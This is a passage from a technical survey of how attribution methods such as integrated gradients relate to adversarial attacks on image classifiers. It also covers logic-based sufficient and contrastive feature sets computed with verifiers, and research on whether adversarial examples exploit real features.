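Repeated runs would show which differences are larger than chance. If insertion scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.008, which is a third of AGI's lead over the saliency map. AGI also chooses classes at random, which adds variation. Results for failed attacks should be reported separately. BIG's localisation averages, for example, include images for which its boundary search failed.

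## Using attributions to build attacks

If an attribution map marks the features that control a network's answer, an attacker should be able to change that answer by altering those features. Several attacks work this way. Most are designed to fool networks other than the one used to compute the map, so their success rates are also evidence about what the attribution scores capture.

### Ranking pixels by saliency

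Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It changes few pixels, but changes each of them a lot. To push an image into a chosen class t, JSMA repeats three steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every class's output with respect to every pixel.
2. Use it to give each pixel a saliency score.
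3. Raise the top-scoring pixels to full brightness, and stop if the network now predicts t.

The score of pixel i is

S_i = ∂F_t/∂x_i × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

A pixel's score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the output for class t or raise the total for the other classes. Another version reverses these conditions to choose pixels to darken.

Papernot and colleagues found that few individual pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their summed derivatives, 4.5 and −5.9, do.

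This example can't occur with softmax probabilities, because they sum to 1, which makes a pixel's two derivatives equal and opposite. Both conditions then reduce to one, and the score becomes (∂F_t/∂x_i)². The best pair is the two pixels with the largest positive derivatives, so JSMA becomes an L1 attack that takes very long steps on two features at a time. The search over pairs does matter for logits, which have no fixed sum.

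On handwritten digits, JSMA reached the chosen class in 97.10% of cases and changed an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) compared versions of JSMA that use the classifier's probabilities and its logits, counting only the easiest target class for each image. Both versions always succeeded on an undefended digit classifier, but the probability version changed 17.9 pixels on average and the logit version changed 52.0.

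The ranking reversed on a network trained with defensive distillation, which makes the probabilities so extreme that their gradients almost vanish. The probability version of the attack fooled this network 0.1% of the time, and the logit version fooled it 100% of the time. An attack can therefore fail because its score function is saturated, even when the network is easy to fool.

JSMA tests a saliency map's ranking of pixels, because a pixel's rank decides whether the attack changes it. But brightening pixels on a digit mostly adds ink to the background, so the top pixels show where a few marks would turn a 1 into a 7 rather than which strokes made the network recognise a 1.

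### Replacing the gradient with integrated gradients

Attackers often have no access to the gradients of the network they want to fool. They can attack a surrogate, a network of their own that does the same task, and hope that the adversarial example transfers. Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, proposed an attack for this purpose, TAIG, whose step is

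x_adv = x − α · sign(IG(f_y, x))

Here f_y is the surrogate's logit for the correct class, and the baseline is a black image. TAIG-S integrates along the usual straight line, while TAIG-R uses a random piecewise-linear path, made by adding noise to evenly spaced points on that line.

TAIG-S uses only the sign of each IG score, which discards most of the attribution. With a black baseline, a pixel's score is its brightness times its average derivative along the path. Brightness is never negative, so it doesn't affect the sign unless the pixel is exactly black. As Huang and Kong point out, TAIG-S in effect averages the gradients of dimmed copies of the image. Exactly black pixels score zero, so the attack doesn't change them. This may be why TAIG-S altered a smaller share of each image than any of the five attacks they compared it with.

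They also argue that the sign of IG approximates the sign of the ordinary gradient. Their argument includes a proof that, in a ReLU network, changing one pixel doesn't affect another pixel's IG score, because second derivatives are zero. The proof fails at the ReLU's kinks, where second derivatives are undefined. For f = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) with a zero baseline, the gradient is zero until x_1 + x_2 reaches 1, so the score of x_1 is x_1 − x_1/(x_1 + x_2). At (1, 1) this score is 0.5, and it rises at a rate of 0.25 as x_2 increases.

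The measured agreement between IG and the gradient is also weak. On a ResNet50, their signs matched for 68% of pixels on the straight path and 58% on the random path, where chance would give 50%. Huang and Kong accept this because they want attacks that transfer to other models rather than the strongest attack on the surrogate.

### Why a path average might transfer

Two made-up networks with one input show how averaging could help:

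f_A(x) = 2x + 0.1 sin(100x)

f_B(x) = 2x + 0.1 sin(130x)

The outputs of both networks rise overall, with a small ripple that differs between them. But the slope of f_A is 2 + 10 cos(100x), which is negative for about 44% of inputs. An attacker who reads the slope at one of these inputs will conclude that raising x lowers the output, which is wrong for any sizeable change and for either network. The average slope between 0 and 1 is 1.95 for f_A and 1.91 for f_B, because integration removes nearly all of the ripple and keeps the trend that the networks share.

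The average doesn't have to start from a baseline, because the average slope of f_A is positive over any interval longer than 0.1. If an IG attack transfers well, the cause could be the averaging or something specific to attribution.

### TAIG against other ways of smoothing

Huang and Kong altered 5,000 ImageNet pictures to fool a ResNet50, then tested the altered pictures on five other networks. All the networks had classified the original pictures correctly. The table gives the average success rate on the five other networks. All attacks in a column used the same number of gradients, either 600, 1,500 or 3,000.

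| Attack | How it smooths | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | Averages 5 rescaled copies | 10.67% | 26.04% | 55.98% |
| NI-VT | Uses gradients at random nearby points | 13.15% | 29.64% | 58.16% |
| TAIG-S | Averages 30 dimmed copies | 13.58% | 33.27% | 63.80% |
| LinBP | Skips some ReLUs when computing gradients | 15.61% | 45.42% | 85.11% |
| TAIG-R | Uses 30 dimmed and noisy copies | 21.99% | 53.73% | 88.15% |

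TAIG-S and SI do nearly the same thing, so the difference between their results probably comes from the number and spacing of the copies. Adding noise to the path, as TAIG-R does, made a larger difference. At ε = 8/255, TAIG-R beat TAIG-S by 20 points, while TAIG-S beat SI by 7.

LinBP's result fits least well with the idea that good attributions make transferable attacks. LinBP ignores some of the network's ReLUs in the backward pass, so it doesn't return the network's true gradient, and attribution scores built from what it returns would generally fail completeness. Its attacks still transferred better than those of straight-line IG at all three budgets.

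Computing the integral more exactly didn't help TAIG-S either. In a separate test on 1,000 images, it averaged 33.48% with 20 points on the path and 33.28% with 70. TAIG-R rose from 53.02% with 20 points to 56.12% with 50, then barely improved up to 200.

Huang and Kong also replaced the plain gradient with IG in existing attacks. One of these, DI, randomly resizes the image at each step. With ε = 0.05, its average success rate rose from 42.47% to 66.38% with straight-path IG and 85.87% with random-path IG. But the IG versions computed about 30 gradients per step, while the original computed only one. A fair control would average the gradients of 30 randomly resized copies at each step.

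Targeted attacks are a stricter test because the other network has to predict the class the attacker chose. At ε = 0.1, TAIG-R achieved this in 26.03% of cases, LinBP in 10.10% and TAIG-S in 5.15%. Untargeted TAIG-S attacks succeeded in 77.15% of cases, so straight-line IG can often make other networks fail but rarely makes them predict the chosen class.

### MIG: are the maps alike, or only the images?

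Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, added momentum, so that each step also follows the IG scores of earlier steps. They call the attack momentum integrated gradients (MIG). The running total is

g_t = μ · g_{t−1} + IG_t / ‖IG_t‖₁

and the image moves along the sign of g_t. As printed, the algorithm adds this step, which would make the network more confident if IG explains the probability of the correct class. The step needs a minus sign, as in TAIG, or the loss as its score function.

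Ma and colleagues compared MIG with MI, a momentum attack that uses ordinary gradients, with the transformer DeiT-B as surrogate and ε = 16/255. They report that MIG's average success rate was 30.12% higher on convolutional networks and 21.92% higher on transformers. However, MIG averages 20 gradients at each step, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of attribution from that of smoothing.

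They give two reasons for the gain. The first, which they call the key factor, is implementation invariance. But the output gradient also satisfies this axiom, so the axiom can't explain why IG does better than the gradient. It also applies only to networks that compute the same function, which a surrogate and its target do not.

Their second reason is that different networks produce similar IG maps for the same picture, as their example heatmaps show. Some of this similarity comes from the picture itself, because IG multiplies every network's average gradients by the same pixel values. For example, if an image has pixel values (0.9, 0.01) and two networks have average gradients (1, 5) and (1, −5), their IG maps are (0.9, 0.05) and (0.9, −0.05), which look almost identical. Yet the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, and a sign attack would move the second pixel up for one network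 and down for the other. It would be useful to compare how often two networks agree on the sign of a pixel's score with how often they agree on the sign of its gradient.

### MuMoDIG: redesigning the path for attack

In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between the two uses of IG. They argue that an explanation depends on the size of each product of gradient and movement, while a transferable attack depends mainly on the gradient's sign. Their attack, MuMoDIG, therefore combines several varied paths and makes each one monotone, so that no pixel reverses direction.

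TAIG-R shows why monotonicity could matter. With 30 segments, a pixel of brightness 0.5 advances by 0.017 per segment on average. At ε = 0.03, the noise can shift it by up to 0.06 in either direction between consecutive turning points, so it moves backwards in about a quarter of the segments. Under TAIG-R's formula, each backward movement reverses the sign of that segment's gradient. An attribution needs these reversals to satisfy completeness, but they add noise when an attack needs only a typical gradient direction.

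In the main experiment, Ren and colleagues attacked several surrogates and tested the resulting adversarial examples on other networks and on five defences. With a ResNet-18 as surrogate, MIG succeeded 50.8% of the time on average. Its average was about 68% on the three other convolutional networks but only 37% on the four transformer-based ones, so its directions remain partly specific to the type of network. Ren and colleagues report that MuMoDIG beat the latest IG-based attack by up to 37.3%, and other leading attacks by 8.4%.

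These totals don't separate the effect of attribution from that of smoothing. Adding points to each path brings the sum closer to the true IG scores, while adding varied paths averages over more of the surrogate's surface. If extra paths raised the success rate more than extra points did, that would favour smoothing as the explanation.

### Weighting a network's internal features

Other attacks attribute the output to the activations of a middle layer, then try to suppress the important ones. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known example, FIA. It makes many copies of the image with randomly deleted pixels and averages the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each activation. The averages become fixed weights Δ, and the attack minimises

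Σ_k Δ_k · h_k(x_adv)

where h_k is the activation of hidden feature k. Each term is a derivative times an activation, like one step of a path attribution that starts from an all-zero layer. Minimising the sum weakens features that support the correct class and strengthens those that oppose it.

The table gives success rates with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. NRDM also attacks a middle layer, but it pushes all activations away from their original values without weighting them.

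| Attack | The surrogate itself | Average of six other networks |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 99.3% | 46.6% |
| NRDM | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| FIA | 89.2% | 73.7% |

The gap between NRDM and FIA is some of the better evidence that importance scores help, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because FIA's weights combine an attribution with an average over masked copies of the image. Testing a version of FIA that computes its weights from the unmasked image alone would separate the two.

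FIA fooled the surrogate less often than MI did, but fooled the other networks far more often. Wang and colleagues average over masked copies to remove what is specific to the surrogate. This helps an attacker but would be a drawback in an explanation, as with AttEXplore.

*Neuron attribution-based attack* (NAA) follows a similar plan, using attributions of middle-layer neurons. According to *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), its successor DANAA measures the neurons' importance along a non-linear path of perturbations. DANAA thus computes attributions along an attack-like path and then uses them to build an attack.

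### Smoothing or shared features?

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) gives the most direct comparison of the two explanations, reporting results for MI, MIG and VMI side by side. VMI is MI with variance tuning added. It corrects each gradient using gradients at random nearby points, without a baseline or any attribution. With a ResNet-34 as surrogate, the average success rate on seven other networks was 29.2% for MI, 36.9% for MIG and 39.1% for VMI. MIG beat VMI on Inception-v3 but lost on the other six.

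In Huang and Kong's experiments, TAIG-S had a success rate 4 to 6 points higher than NI-VT, a variance-tuning attack, at ε = 8/255 and 16/255 when both used the same number of gradients, but the two were level at 4/255 and 0.1. Smoothing near the image therefore achieves most, perhaps all, of what a path from a black baseline does. IG may still pick out shared features, but that isn't needed to explain these success rates.

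The choice of surrogate also matters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which uses both PGD and MIG, finds that robust networks make better surrogates. Either explanation could account for this, since adversarial training can make a network's gradients steadier and make it rely on features that other networks use.

Proving that IG finds shared features wouldn't show that its scores explain one network's decision. Suppose network A computes 3x_1 + x_2 and network B computes x_2 alone. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the correct attribution for A is 3 for x_1 and 1 for x_2. An attacker who follows it and changes only x_1 will have no effect on B. A map that wrongly ranked x_2 first would give a more transferable attack, since x_2 affects both networks.

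The sign attacks are also limited as evidence because they move nearly every pixel equally far, so they don't use the ranking that people read from a heatmap. An attack limited to a few pixels, as in JSMA, would use that ranking. One could choose the pixels with IG, repeat the attack with pixels chosen by an average of nearby gradients, and compare how often each succeeds on the network that the map is meant to explain.

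## Finding feature sets that rule out every attack

Logic-based methods, which need no gradients, look for a set of features that determines the prediction whatever values the other features take. Any attack that leaves such a set unchanged will fail. None of the attribution methods described so far gives this guarantee for its highest-scoring features.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Let v be an input that a model assigns to class c. A set S of features is sufficient if the following statement is true:

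every input x with x_i = v_i for all i in S also belongs to class c

The set of all features is always sufficient, because fixing them all leaves nothing to change. The informative sufficient sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if they lose any feature. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the class while all other features stay fixed. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) uses the field's usual names, calling minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations and contrastive sets contrastive explanations.

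Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (x_1) and either savings (x_2) or a guarantor (x_3):

f = x_1 AND (x_2 OR x_3)

One applicant has an income, savings and a guarantor, so the input is (1, 1, 1). Income and savings guarantee approval, and so do income and a guarantor, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The applicant would be refused after losing the income, or after losing both the savings and the guarantor, but not after losing only one of those two. The contrastive sets are therefore {1} and {2, 3}.

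### Why each kind of set determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one feature with each of them. In the loan example, {1, 2} and {1, 3} are the minimal hitting sets of {1} and {2, 3}, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this relationship holds for any classifier and input.

A sufficient set S hits every contrastive set, meaning it shares at least one feature with each. If S missed some contrastive set C, an attacker could alter the class by changing only features in C, while every feature in S kept its value, so S wouldn't be sufficient. Conversely, any set S that hits every contrastive set is sufficient. If it weren't, some change outside S would alter the class, and the changed features would include a contrastive set that S misses. The sufficient sets are therefore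 exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

The converse holds because changing the features in a set C can alter the class exactly when the features outside C aren't sufficient. They aren't sufficient exactly when no minimal sufficient set lies entirely outside C, which means that C shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient set. The minimal sets with this property are the contrastive sets.

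Ignatiev and colleagues took the result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. It implies, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states separately, that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set.

An earlier, often-cited duality applies to the whole model instead of one input. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that forces a class, and a counterexample as a minimal set that forces some other class. Every explanation must contradict every counterexample on at least one feature, because otherwise one input could match both and the model would have to give it two classes.

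The two dualities can give different explanations for the same applicant. An income and a guarantor together force approval for any applicant, so they form an explanation in the 2019 sense. However, an applicant with an income and savings but no guarantor, (1, 1, 0), doesn't match that explanation. This applicant's only minimal sufficient set is {1, 2}, and the contrastive sets are {1} and {2}.

### From sets to scores

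*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) scores each feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it, called its formal feature attribution. For the applicant with all three features, income scores 1, and savings and the guarantor score 0.5 each.

A weighted version divides one point equally among the features of each set and then averages over the sets. The weighting matters when the sets differ in size. For x_1 OR (x_2 AND x_3) at (1, 1, 1), the sets are {1} and {2, 3}, so plain counting gives every feature 0.5 even though x_1 is enough on its own. The weighted scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) identifies plain counting with the Holler–Packel index and the weighted version with the Deegan–Packel index, both of which measure the power of voters in a coalition.

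Comparing these scores with gradient methods requires a smooth version of the loan model. The function x_1(x_2 + x_3 − x_2x_3) gives the same answers as the original model whenever all the features are 0 or 1.

| Method at (1, 1, 1) | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted version | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
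| Attack path, L2 or L∞, down to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attack changes only the income. While either the savings or the guarantor is present, changing the other makes no difference, so both have a derivative of zero. The attack finds the contrastive set {1} but misses {2, 3}, so its zeros for savings and the guarantor don't mean that they are irrelevant.

Formal feature attribution depends on how the data record the facts, so *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) goes too far in calling it an "unbiased" measure of influence. Suppose the bank stores the savings twice, as x_2 and x_4, and the model accepts either copy. The sets become {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, and the guarantor's score falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although nothing about the applicant has changed. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that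 ignoring such links between features can cause an explosion in the number of redundant explanations.

### Listing all the sets

Exact counting requires finding every minimal sufficient set, and there can be a huge number of them. For example, a model that outputs yes when at least 15 of 30 features are present has 155,117,520 minimal sufficient sets at the input where all 30 are present.

The duality gives a way to search for them. The search needs a verifier, a program that either finds an input with a different class or proves that none exists. At each step, the algorithm fixes a smallest hitting set of the contrastive sets found so far and asks the verifier whether the class can still change. For the loan applicant, the search could run as follows:

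| Features fixed | Verifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0) gives a refusal | Contrastive set {1} |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) gives a refusal | Contrastive set {2, 3} |
| {1, 2} | No refusal possible | Sufficient set |
| {1, 3} | No refusal possible | Sufficient set |

In the first row, the algorithm drops x_3 from the changed features because losing the income is enough. After the fourth row no new minimal hitting set remains, so the list is complete. Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), using contrastive sets is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly. According to *Towards Formal XAI* (2022), a useful first step is to find each feature that can change the class alone, because it belongs to every sufficient set.

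Ignatiev and colleagues (2019) tested such a search on networks that distinguish a handwritten 5 from a 6. The images were black and white, and only a small patch of pixels could vary. For the 5, this patch had 20 pixels, and the search found 20 explanations of one pixel each and one counterexample, in which the whole patch was white. The explanations show that any one black pixel in the patch is enough to keep the answer at 5. Scoring each pixel by the share of explanations that include it would give every pixel 0.05, and a heatmap of these equal scores would not show that one black pixel is enough.

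### Limiting the size of the change

A guarantee against every possible change is often too demanding for a photograph, since an attacker who can set the free pixels to any value can usually change the class. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) therefore restricts the guarantee to inputs within a distance ε of v, measured by the same norms as an attack budget. A set S is sufficient within ε if changing only the features outside S cannot produce an adversarial example within that distance. The hitting-set duality still holds, because its proof works for any collection of allowed inputs.

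Their example has three real-valued features and assigns class 1 if 0 < x_1 < 2 and 4x_1 ≥ x_2 + x_3. At the input (1, 1, 1), with distance measured by the L1 norm, the explanation depends on ε:

| Distance ε | Contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | None | The empty set |
| Above 0.5, up to 2 | {1} | {1} |
| Above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

When ε is at most 0.5, no adversarial example exists, so no feature needs to stay fixed and every formal feature attribution is zero. These zeros don't mean that the features are irrelevant. When ε is between 0.5 and 2, lowering x_1 can change the class, but raising the other two features can't. Beyond 2, raising x_2 or x_3 alone can change it. The choice of ε therefore affects the explanation much as the choice of baseline affects IG, and ε should be reported with any published feature set.

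Huang and Marques-Silva also state that the number of minimal sufficient sets never falls as ε grows, but their own counterexample to a related claim shows that it can. In that example, an attacker with a small L∞ budget has to change two features together, while one with a larger budget can change either alone. The minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2} for the small budget but only {1, 2} for the larger one, so the number falls from two to one.

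### Deleting features one at a time

If listing every set is too expensive, a verifier can still find one minimal sufficient set with the deletion algorithm:

1. Start with all features fixed.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether an adversarial example now exists within ε.
3. If it does, fix the feature again. If the verifier proves that none exists, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

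For the loan applicant, freeing the income allows a refusal, so the income stays fixed. Freeing the savings does not allow a refusal, so the savings stay free. Freeing the guarantor as well would allow one, so the guarantor stays fixed, and the result is {1, 3}, the income and the guarantor. Testing the guarantor before the savings would give {1, 2}, the income and the savings.

The result is minimal because fixing fewer features never rules out an adversarial example that was already possible. If freeing a feature allowed an adversarial example while many others were fixed, freeing it still allows one at the end, when fewer are fixed.

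The algorithm needs exactly one verifier call per feature. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so with a limit of 60 seconds per call, a run could take up to 35 days. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes computing these explanations as no harder than deciding robustness, apart from the number of features, but for images that number accounts for much of the running time.

Testing features separately and then freeing all the harmless ones together would be faster but wrong, because in the loan example savings and the guarantor are each safe to free alone but not together. Huang and Marques-Silva adapt QuickXplain, an algorithm that tests groups of features, which reduces the number of calls when the final set is small.

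If a verifier call times out, the algorithm keeps the undecided feature fixed, so the set is still sufficient but may not be minimal. Replacing the verifier with a gradient attack could make the set insufficient, because the algorithm would free a feature whenever the attack failed. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat around x = 2, so a gradient attack starting there never moves, and the algorithm would wrongly free x, the only feature.

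A successful attack, on the other hand, proves that an adversarial example exists, so a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) first runs a 10-step PGD attack. If the attack fails, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's logit minus the highest other logit, over all the allowed inputs. A positive bound proves that no adversarial example exists. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU, treats its "on" and "off" cases separately and tries again, which can double the work with every split.

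Even a completed proof guarantees only that the predicted class will not change. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the proof places no limit on the model's confidence. With two classes, the probability of the original class could fall from 0.99 to 0.51 while the features in the sufficient set stay fixed.

### How large the networks can be

Earlier exact methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva used the verifier Marabou to explain 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks had only five inputs, so each explanation took five calls to Marabou. Explanations took longer to compute for the larger of the two values of ε.

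De Palma and colleagues reached a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, which its developers had trained to be easy to verify. They compared the standard deletion rule with a new one that labels a pixel "unknown" after a timeout and lets it change in later calls. The new rule gives the attacker more freedom, so the verifier finds adversarial examples more easily. These are averages over three images from each dataset:

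| Images and rule | Pixels in the set | Adversarial example found | Unknown | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 452 of 784 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| Digits, new rule | 457 of 784 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 731 of 1,024 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10, new rule | 733 of 1,024 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

Under the standard rule, every pixel is in the set because the verifier ran out of time, so the minimal sets could be much smaller. The new rule identifies pixels that helped to change the prediction, but its adversarial examples may also alter the unknown pixels, so they don't prove that an identified pixel is necessary when the unknown ones stay fixed. The sets are also large partly because the test allowed large perturbations. For CIFAR-10, ε was 16/255, eight times the training budget.

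*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses the bounds themselves to free many pixels at once. For each rival class, the method calculates a linear upper bound on the rival's logit minus the predicted class's logit, and the most each pixel could add to that difference. If the rival is at least 2 behind and three pixels could add at most 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, any two are safe to free together, but freeing all three might close the gap. Summing these amounts accounts for the pixels' joint effect, which testing them separately would miss. The paper reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The sets are minimal only relative to the bounds, so loose bounds make them larger than necessary.

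Attack-path methods are much faster, with MFABA taking a fraction of a second per photograph. Their attributions could also help the verifier, because the order in which it tries to delete pixels strongly affects the size of the final set. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, the average set contained 737 pixels with one ordering and 352 with another. Boumazouza and colleagues note that choosing a good order is circular, since it requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation is meant to show that. An attack-path attribution could provide a rough order by listing the lowest-scoring pixels first. If its scores were wrong, the final set might be larger than necessary, but it would still be sufficient.

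## Judging whether attack and attribution are one procedure

The case for treating attack and attribution as one procedure is simplest for a linear classifier, where the shortest Euclidean attack and the saliency map both lie along the normal to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues call this normal the only vector that faithfully explains such a classifier's decisions. In deep networks, the attack, the saliency map and the normal do not coincide, but the path identity still holds for any attack path.

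Using an attack also means that the network, not the user, determines the baseline. A targeted attack can be used to answer a contrastive question, such as why the network read a digit as a 5 and not as a 6. Zhuo and Ge cite work in philosophy and psychology suggesting that people explain unexpected events through contrasts of this kind. Zhuo and Ge explained handwritten 5s against references from three other classes, 3, 6 and 9, and each time the map highlighted the areas that distinguish the two digits. Some of these areas are empty in the 5. For example, turning a 5 into a 6 requires adding ink where the 5 has none. IG with a black baseline can't highlight these empty areas.

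These advantages matter only if attacks work by changing something the network relies on, because we can learn little about ordinary predictions from the paths of attacks that merely exploit accidental faults.

### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks change features the network really uses. The paper counts any function of the input as a feature, from the value of a single pixel to how furry an animal looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has changed the input within the budget. The argument depends on features that are useful but not robust.

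They analyse this idea for two classes of normally distributed data. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Both features separate the classes equally well. The most accurate classifier predicts from the sign of x_1 + 10x_2 and is right about 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only x_1. An L∞ attack on the input (1, 0.1) needs a budget of only about 0.18. The attack reduces x_1 to 0.82 but makes x_2 negative, so x_2 points to the wrong class. The attack-path attribution gives x_2 91% of the score, which correctly shows where the classifier is vulnerable.

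Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real attacks exploit such features. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled the image with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to humans. They trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
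|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, target class determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training images for the last row, the label never matched the visible object, so a network that relied on the object would have failed on the test images. The network instead scored above the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so the attacks must have added patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

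This result helps defend noisy attack-path maps. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as networks rely on non-robust features. A map that looks like noise may therefore be accurate, and a method that cleans it up may hide what the network used. But the experiment shows only that some attacks exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images.

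### How the claim has fared since 2019

The experiment has held up well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that initially sceptical research groups published commentaries in the journal *Distill* but ended up replicating and extending the findings. Later disputes have mostly been about what the result means.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using classification and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They measured the accuracy of a linear classifier applied to what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy obtained with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four training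 methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This weakens the claim that these features are real properties of the objects in the pictures. It does little to weaken the case for attack-path attribution, because that method explains one trained network, and an accurate explanation should include any shortcut the network uses.

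Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, raise a more serious difficulty. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so their directions overlap and activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the feature "dog" by 0.05. Raising all 50 by 0.2 adds 0.5 to the "dog" activation, even if the picture contains none of the 50. The attack succeeds through features that the network uses on other pictures but did not use on this one. An attack-path map would highlight the pixels that activate those features, and a user would wrongly take those pixels as reasons for the original prediction.

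Gorton and Lewis tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in a standard network as in a robust one. The evidence from ResNet18, a real network, is weaker because they could not change its superposition directly. They only estimated it from how accurately another network could reconstruct ResNet18's activations from a few features at a time. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to vulnerability, using toy models and public datasets.

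Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some adversarial examples change predictive features of the data, while others are "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular network. To tell the two apart, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seed. They class an example as a bug if the average output of these four networks barely changes under the attack.

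They also tested both types under the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Examples from an ordinary PGD attack on CIFAR-10 kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to transfer to other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time.

In a standard network, bugs were common among the successful attacks with small budgets, while attacks with larger budgets mostly changed predictive features. This is a problem for BIG, which looks for the closest adversarial example. A nearby baseline keeps the explanation local, but it may be more likely to lie in a blind spot. MFABA has the same problem when it stops after a very short path. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two types probably form a continuum, but their result suggests that applying the training-time changes to the end point of the attack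 would be an easy check. If the label usually goes back to the original class, the map probably describes a bug.

### What would flip the answer and what produced it

Even when an attack changes features that the network uses, those features need not be the ones that produced the prediction. Suppose a spam filter computes

score = links − 4 × known sender − 2

and marks a message as spam when the score is positive. A message with three links from an unknown sender scores 1. Compared with an empty message from an unknown sender, IG gives the links a score of 3 and the sender a score of 0. An L∞ attack gives the links 20% of its total and the sender 80%, because a small change to the sender feature lowers the score four times as much. An L1 attack gives the sender everything. IG ranks the links first, and both attacks rank the sender first.

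A defender of unification can reply that both rankings come from the same formula with different baselines. IG explains why the message scored higher than an empty one, while the attack shows the easiest way the message could have passed the filter. People also cite absences as causes, as in "the filter blocked it because you weren't in its address book". On this view, the disagreement is about which comparison the user wants, and there is no special reason to treat IG's ranking as the right one.

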